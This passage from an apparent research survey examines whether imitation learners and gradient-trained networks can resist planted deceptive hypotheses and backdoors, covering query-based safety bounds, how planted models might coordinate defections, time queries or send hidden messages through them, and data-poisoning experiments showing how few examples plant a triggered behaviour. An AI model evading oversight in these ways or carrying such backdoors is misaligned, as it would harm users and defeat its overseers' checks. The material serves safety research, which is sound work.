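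For demonstrators who act at random, Christiano conjectures that the learner needs on the order of ε²/δ² queries, because a planted model could then do harm through small shifts in probability. If planted models had a 10-bit advantage, this would mean about a million queries instead of about a thousand, though nobody in the discussion proves the conjecture. Cohen warns that replacing definite answers with probabilities can cause trouble, since probabilities that shrink to zero may still have an infinite sum.

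Kosoy's safety assumptions are also open to question. Elsewhere in the discussion, Kosoy points out that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action came from a different harmless model. Christiano asks whether waiting for an answer is always safe, since many AI systems might stop to wait at the same time.

### Fewer queries under stronger assumptions

Later work reduces how often the learner must ask for help by assuming more about the world. The method of Plaut and colleagues asks when a proposed action has no precedent in a similar situation. Its limit on the number of wrong choices grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. With 2¹⁰⁰ policies and a random query at one step in ten, the limit is about 13,900.

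Their similarity assumption can break the symmetry in Christiano's hard case. Suppose the right action is the same in all *N* decisions. If the decisions are similar, the right action soon has a precedent and the catastrophic one never does, so the learner can make most of the decisions without help. If the decisions are very different, the learner still has to ask for help with almost every one.

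An earlier method, by Kosoy (2019), also handles irreversible actions. Plaut and colleagues explain that it assumes a finite number of situations, and that its bound grows in proportion to that number. In return, the learner can eventually do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

Queries matter less if the world restarts after each attempt, as when a driving system gets a new car after every crash. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) studies this setting, where the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. It proves that, in general, querying the expert during an attempt can't improve much on copying recorded demonstrations. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) considers a learner that has recorded data from both its training environment and the one where it will act. Its guarantees don't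 require interaction with the second environment, but operators may not have recorded data for a situation that has never occurred.

None of these results improves the quartic bound in the general setting of Cohen and colleagues, where nothing restarts and similar situations may require completely different actions.

### Would planted hypotheses defect together?

One query removes every model that is defecting at that step, so the number of queries needed depends on how many different steps the planted models defect at. If 10³⁰ of them defected at a total of only a million different steps, a million queries would be enough to remove them all.

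Cohen expects planted models to share the best moments, arguing that none would benefit individually from spreading out. Spreading out would help the models as a group by using up the demonstrator's time, but it wouldn't help the model that moved away from its best moment. Cohen compares this to firms that compete until none makes a profit, even though all would gain from higher prices.

Christiano finds the comparison unconvincing because a firm that could sell in other countries would leave a crowded one, and he expects competent models to avoid crowded moments in the same way.

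Christiano also quantifies the possible harm. Suppose the learner will make at most a billion queries and there are two billion competent planted models. Then some of the two billion best opportunities for harm must have at most a one-half chance of triggering a query. A model that defects at one of those opportunities will achieve, on average, at least half of what it would if nobody intervened.

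Cohen replies that the learner queries in response to a model's defection, rather than dividing its queries among opportunities in advance. If α is small enough, every harmful defection therefore triggers a query. A planted model could succeed only if the operators had already lost patience with earlier defections and raised α. No model has an incentive to defect first, since it would lose its weight and only the others would benefit.

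Christiano's argument seems right for a learner with a fixed number of queries, and Cohen's for one that can always ask again. Cohen prefers to measure how much help the learner needs by the long-run share of steps with a query, so defections that are far enough apart add little. This measure is reasonable for a system supervised by permanent staff, but less so if 10³⁰ models could still defect, because the share might not fall in the time anyone could run the system.

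Evan Hubinger suspects that planted models would coordinate. Cohen argues that they can't influence one another and that any model could take advantage of the others' restraint. Hubinger answers that the list also contains models that cooperate unconditionally, and that these should outlast the rest. Cohen believes the extra instructions needed for such cooperation would greatly reduce these models' prior weight. Another participant suggests that a planted model might prefer a stranger's success to the end of the experiment. Cohen thinks few would, because a world shaped by a stranger's goals would probably be worth little to them.

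Coordination is most dangerous when α is too large. Koen Holtman, another participant, imagines 10¹⁰ equally weighted models, where all but the true one would kill the demonstrator at the same step. With α at 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 models, so the true model has a one in a million chance of being among them. The imitator would almost certainly kill the demonstrator. Later queries would get no response, and the imitator would learn to copy a demonstrator who does nothing. With α at 10⁻¹¹, the top set includes every model, and a single query removes all the false ones.

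### Imperfect models and badly timed queries

Abram Demski, who wrote *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, objects that any practical list of models is unlikely to include the true one. Cohen argues that assuming the list includes it is more realistic for imitation, because the imitator's computer can be larger than the person it models. Demski replies that an exact copy of a person would still be one of an enormous number of candidates. Even 100 neurons with ten settings each would give 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities.

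If no model is exact, an honest approximation can drop out of the top set through bad luck. Suppose it predicts the demonstrator's taste in flowers well but predicts food decisions worse than a planted rival does, losing half a bit to the rival on each one. With α at 10⁻⁴, 27 food decisions in a row are enough to remove the approximation. The remaining models could then agree on a harmful action, and the imitator would not query.

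Demski regards the timing of queries as the most serious problem, because planted models can control when one occurs. A self-driving car might hand control to a person in the middle of a swerve. Operators could warn the demonstrator a few seconds before a possible query, but this would cause some false alarms and require the learner to predict the disagreement that triggers the query.

Demski also worries that planted models could use queries to communicate with the outside world. Choosing which of a million steps to query on conveys only about 20 bits, and a model that gives the demonstrator's actual choice a probability of zero can do this only once, but a large group of models could send much more. Kosoy adds that queries offer no protection against a model that causes harm through the physical side effects of its computation rather than through its predictions.

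Operators can't solve the timing problem by keeping the learner somewhere safe until it has finished querying. A short program can specify a step extremely far in the future, so the learner could still query at any time after it leaves.

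## Do networks trained by gradient descent follow the same rules?

Networks trained by gradient descent approximately follow the mixture's rules for common behaviours, but the evidence is much weaker for rare ones such as selective defection. The mixture keeps every hypothesis and adjusts their weights, whereas gradient descent keeps a single network, whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), measures the network's error on a small random batch of examples, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with another batch. The trained network therefore doesn't come with a list of rival hypotheses and their posterior weights.

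Researchers connect trained networks to Bayesian mixtures by treating the finished network as a random draw. Training starts from random parameters and uses random batches, so repeating it gives a different network each time. If the chance of getting each behaviour equals its posterior weight, results about the weights also apply to these chances. Suppose planted hypotheses hold 1% of the weight and the truth holds the rest. The mixture's forecast at a trigger is then off by at most one percentage point, but a random draw has a 1% chance of giving a planted network, whose forecasts are not averaged with the truth's.

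### Prior weight as a share of parameter settings

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines a function's prior weight as the probability that a network with random parameters computes it. Training data rule out every function that gets a training example wrong, and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one gives the posterior. A developer could sample from this posterior by drawing random parameters until a draw fitted all the data.

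Suppose that 400 out of a billion random settings fit the data. Of these, 380 compute the right function, and 20 compute a function that differs only by giving a harmful answer on one input that never appears in training. This second function then has a posterior weight of 5%. As in the mixture, more data of the same kind can't change the 19 to 1 odds.

Mingard and colleagues measured how close SGD comes to this posterior. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starts, stopping each one when it classified every training example correctly. They then counted how often each pattern of answers appeared on a test set. They estimated the Bayesian probabilities of the same patterns with a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

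The SGD and Bayesian probabilities agreed closely for images of digits and clothes, as well as for film reviews and ionosphere measurements. They also agreed for several variants of SGD, although choices such as batch size made small differences. The Bayesian probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and both methods strongly favoured simple functions with few errors.

The experiment gives good evidence about the behaviours that training usually produces, but weak evidence about planted ones. It identifies a function by its outputs on the test set, so a network that defects only on inputs outside that set counts as identical to an honest one. A million runs would also be unlikely to reveal a behaviour that training produces once in a billion runs.

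*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the prior weight of Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters. The estimated chance that random initial parameters give a model within 0.01 nats of Pythia 31M's behaviour is one in 10 to the power 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits in the units used for program lengths.

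For safety, the important quantity is the ratio between this weight and the weight of a planted model that behaves the same way on ordinary inputs. A head start of 100 bits would be less than a ten-millionth of the total. The estimate is far too rough to detect it, since the simplest version of the method gives answers that are too small by millions of orders of magnitude, and the improved version reduces this error without eliminating it.

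There is some evidence that bad behaviour has less prior weight. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that fit their training data but generalize badly fill a smaller share of parameter space. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports a similar result for image classifiers trained with extra mislabelled examples, equal to about 3% of the original set. They fitted the original data as well as ordinary classifiers did, but typically filled noticeably less volume. However, they made errors on many ordinary images. A network that defects on a single trigger is much closer to an honest one, so its volume may be only slightly smaller.

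### How singular learning theory weighs fit against volume

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a formula for the posterior weight of a whole region of parameter space. A model is "singular" if, among other things, many parameter settings can produce the same function, and *Patterning* (2026) points out that deep neural networks have this property. Suppose that the best setting in a region has an average loss of *L* nats per example. After *n* examples, the region's weight is roughly proportional to

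$$e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$$

The first factor rewards a good fit. The second depends on λ, the learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. If *V(c)* is the volume of settings whose loss is within *c* of the best, then for small *c*

$$V(c)\ \propto\ c^{\lambda}$$

up to a slowly varying factor. After *n* examples, a setting whose average loss is 1/*n* worse than the best has lost only one nat in total. The settings that still count are therefore those within about 1/*n* of the best, and their volume is proportional to *n* to the power −λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the formula in logarithmic form, as *nL* + λ ln *n*, with a smaller correction that grows like ln ln *n*.

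A network with only two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows why volume matters. If the loss exceeds its minimum by *a*² + *b*², the settings whose loss is within one millionth of the minimum form a disc with an area of about 0.000003, and λ is 1. If the loss exceeds its minimum by just *a*², *b* has no effect and these settings form a strip. If *b* can vary over a range of length 1, the strip's area is 0.002, more than 600 times as large as the disc's, and λ is ½.

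When two regions fit equally well, the odds in favour of the one with the smaller coefficient λ grow like *n* raised to the difference between the two coefficients. Two separate hypotheses in a list that fit equally well instead keep the same odds as data accumulate. The odds between regions change because each region contains many slightly imperfect parameter settings, which further data rule out, and a region that needs more precise parameters loses a larger share of them.

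This effect could be strong enough to overcome a large head start. Suppose a planted region starts with an advantage of 2¹⁰⁰ and fits the data as well as the honest region, but has a larger λ. The table shows how many examples are needed under the formula to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the honest region.

| Difference in λ | Examples needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 1.3 × 10³³ |
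| 2 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 5 | 4.2 million |
| 10 | about 2,000 |

Data could therefore remove a planted behaviour without containing its trigger, but only if the planted network needs more precise parameters to give its ordinary answers. A network that works out each answer in a roundabout way might need them, but an honest network with extra machinery that stays off on every training input need not. If small parameter changes don't switch the machinery on, training data don't constrain its parameters, so it adds nothing to λ and the odds stay fixed. If the planted network has the smaller λ, more data will favour it.

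### Does SGD really sample from the posterior?

Two papers give conditions under which SGD would behave like Bayesian sampling. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) considers SGD with a constant step size, which moves towards a minimum of the loss and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of its positions approximates the posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would match a standard method for sampling the posterior if the noise from its random batches were constant over time, equally strong in every direction and of the right overall strength.

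Scherlis and Belrose think real networks probably don't sample from the posterior. Gradient descent with carefully chosen added noise does so in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary SGD also has the wrong distribution within a single low-loss region, compared with the Bayesian one. They find it reasonable to make the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in each low-loss region is proportional to the region's prior volume. This would still let researchers estimate the chance of a planted network from volumes, if planted and honest networks occupy separate regions.

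They also suggest that Adam and similar optimizers, which adjust the step size for each parameter, partly undo the advantage that simple functions get from their larger volume. Mingard and colleagues found only slight differences between such optimizers and SGD, but their experiments used much simpler tasks than language modelling.

Singular learning theory has a similar status. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes it as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and conjectural for SGD. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment, citing experiments in which the theory's tools gave useful information about networks trained in the ordinary way.

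Proofs are harder to find. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies a noisy form of gradient descent, but its theory excludes networks that use non-analytic functions, such as the popular ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists problems that mathematicians could help solve, including the question of which fitting algorithm training selects.

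### A bound on the chance of training a dangerous predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that doesn't require training to be Bayesian. It considers a network that learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language, using a loss that measures how far its answers are from that posterior. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimate, would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much. The paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm by more than a set threshold compared with never answering.

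The proof sorts predictors into narrow bands by loss. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the parameters are random. Assume that training never multiplies the dangerous fraction of a band by more than *C*. Then, at every step of training,

$$P(\text{dangerous})\ \le\ C\times R$$

The dangerous fraction of each band is at most *C* times *R*, so the overall fraction, which is an average over the bands, is also at most *C* times *R*. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a training run producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

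Comparing predictors with equal loss weakens the assumption needed about *C*. Training makes low-loss networks far more common, but that alone doesn't raise *C*, because all the networks in a narrow band have nearly the same loss. If the chance of getting a network depended only on its prior volume and its loss, *C* would be close to 1. *C* therefore measures how far training departs from the Bayesian picture in favour of dangerous predictors.

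Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger at 100 points in the chatbot's conversations with each one. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 errors would be 10 to the power −20,000.

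The number in the example depends on the errors being independent, although the theorem doesn't require this. A single internal rule that understates a certain danger could cause all 10,000 errors together. If one predictor in a trillion had such a rule, *R* would be at least one in a trillion. If one error were enough to cause the harm, as it may be for a planted hypothesis, the same 1% would give a bound of at least 1%.

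Rarity at random initialization doesn't by itself stop training from finding a predictor either. Far fewer than one in 10^20,000 random networks behave like Pythia 31M, yet training found that behaviour because the loss gradient led there. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing comparable leads towards the dangerous predictors within a band. Their training process never rewards a predictor for the real-world consequences of its answers, which rules out reinforcement learning on those consequences. Dangerous predictors could then become more common only if they happened to share some feature that training responds to, such as unusually large gradients.

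The paper also acknowledges that the argument for a small *R* can fail if harmful errors lie along flat directions, where changing the parameters barely affects the loss and the volume is large. A defection on an input that training never tests seems to be this kind of error. Bengio and colleagues require the loss to give some weight to questions about the specified harm, which should help, but a finite training run can't test every trigger.

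They describe the theorem as "algebraic" given the limit on *C*, so most of the argument for safety depends on that assumption and on the size of *R*. Neither *C* nor *R* can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would disprove a claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

The argument also excludes adversarially curated data, including deliberate poisoning. Finally, it measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, not the true state of the world. If planted hypotheses already dominated the posterior, a predictor could match it perfectly, count as safe and still cause harm.

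### How many poisoned examples plant a behaviour?

Poisoning experiments show how quickly real networks learn a planted behaviour from examples of it. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models of several sizes and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the behaviour at every size. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. Poisoning with only 100 documents failed.

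Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, gave similar results. For Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the planted behaviour appear in more than 80% of tests across the same range of dataset sizes.

For the mixture, the number of poisoned examples needed is the planted hypothesis's prior disadvantage in bits divided by the bits each example contributes. The total amount of data doesn't appear in this calculation either.

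But the networks also depended on things that make no difference to a Bayesian. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) by a factor of 16 reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The order of the examples mattered too. In Llama 3.1 8B, 20 poisoned examples could plant a behaviour at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, after the model had trained on clean examples. A Bayesian who treats examples as independent reaches the same posterior whatever their order. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for the effect of order, but suspect that clean fine-tuning changes the parameters in a way that makes the behaviour harder to learn.

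### Does clean training remove a planted behaviour?

Clean examples without the trigger don't count against a planted hypothesis in the mixture, but training on them can make a network forget the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues planted a behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B and then fine-tuned the model on clean data. After 100,000 examples the behaviour had almost disappeared, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

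Forgetting was much slower in another model, Pythia 6.9B, during continued pretraining on clean text. The behaviour's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the one before. Forgetting probably happens because a network uses the same parameters for many purposes. Training on clean text shifts parameters that the planted behaviour also needs, and nothing in the data pushes them back.

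In earlier work, published in 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted two behaviours in one of Anthropic's Claude models by fine-tuning it, and both survived standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues' summary of the results, the behaviours lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour removed them most effectively, especially from smaller models.

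Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a behaviour planted in pretraining could survive entirely clean later training, especially in the larger models. In 32 attempts at each triggered prompt, the behaviour appeared at least once on 13% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 93% for one with 4 billion. If this trend continues, developers of large models can't count on clean training to remove such behaviour, and the mixture's pessimistic prediction may be the safer guide.

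The content of the clean data can matter more than its quantity. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight behaviours in language models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Triggers in the text set off the behaviours, which included switching to another language and repeating a fixed sentence. Llama 3.1 8B kept the behaviours after 20 training steps on ordinary text, or about 20,000 passages. In a second run of the same length, about 200 of the passages contained one of the triggers followed by normal text, and the behaviour tied to that trigger largely disappeared.

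The mixture would predict both results, but Bouger and colleagues also found that removing one behaviour could weaken others whose triggers never appeared. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model not to switch to German also stopped it from switching to French. This would not happen in a mixture that treated each planted behaviour as a separate hypothesis.

Souly and colleagues saw a related effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the planted behaviour was to answer in German. Fine-tuning the model on 100 German questions with English answers and no trigger reduced the behaviour's success rate to below 30%. The network apparently applied what it learned about German questions to prompts that contained the trigger.

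Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could use this by planting some behaviours and then removing them, in the hope of removing an attacker's behaviours too. The method looks useful against behaviours that resemble the planted ones. But in the researchers' experiments, removing other kinds of behaviour left the fixed-sentence behaviours almost unchanged. A developer wouldn't know in advance which kind an attacker had chosen.

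### How clean data can strengthen a planted behaviour

Clean data can also make a planted behaviour much stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a fixed set of poisoned examples, with and without additional clean ones. The last two columns show how often the behaviour appeared when the trigger was present.

| Network | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate without clean data | Rate with clean data |
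| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Answering in German | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | Writing as if in the 19th century | 600 | 20,000 | 8% | 72% |
| Small image classifier | Reading other digits as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 10% | 61% |

Without the trigger, the behaviours remained rare. Longer training doesn't explain the German result, because Qwen3-8B never answered in German after the same number of steps on the poisoned examples alone. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate was 0% when all or none were poisoned and peaked at 59% when 30% were poisoned. Clean examples had the strongest effect when they closely resembled the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect on its own.

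Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to data while penalizing large weights. Suppose the tendency to show the behaviour is the sum of a task effect and a trigger effect. The task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the data can't separate their effects. If the network represents the task three times as strongly as the trigger, a weight one third as large gives the task the same effect. Ridge regression with a small penalty then attributes 90% of the behaviour to the task and 10% to the trigger.

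Clean examples contain the same task without the behaviour. With enough of them, the effect of the task falls to nearly zero, and the regression attributes almost all of the behaviour to the trigger. The behaviour then appears wherever the trigger does, including in conversations unrelated to the original task.

This is compatible with Bayesian learning. Ridge regression gives the most probable coefficients under a normal prior. In the mixture, one hypothesis links the behaviour to the task and another to the trigger. Both fit the poisoned examples, but clean examples eliminate the first, and its weight passes to the second. The planted hypothesis in the three-hypothesis example gained weight from the erring one in the same way.

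The same mechanism may also explain why Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference. Their fine-tuning sets for Llama 3.1 8B always contained as many harmful requests without the trigger as with it, so the model had the necessary contrast from the start. A developer who checks a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone removes that contrast. That model may behave normally, and the planted behaviour may appear only when the developer trains on the dataset mixed with clean examples.
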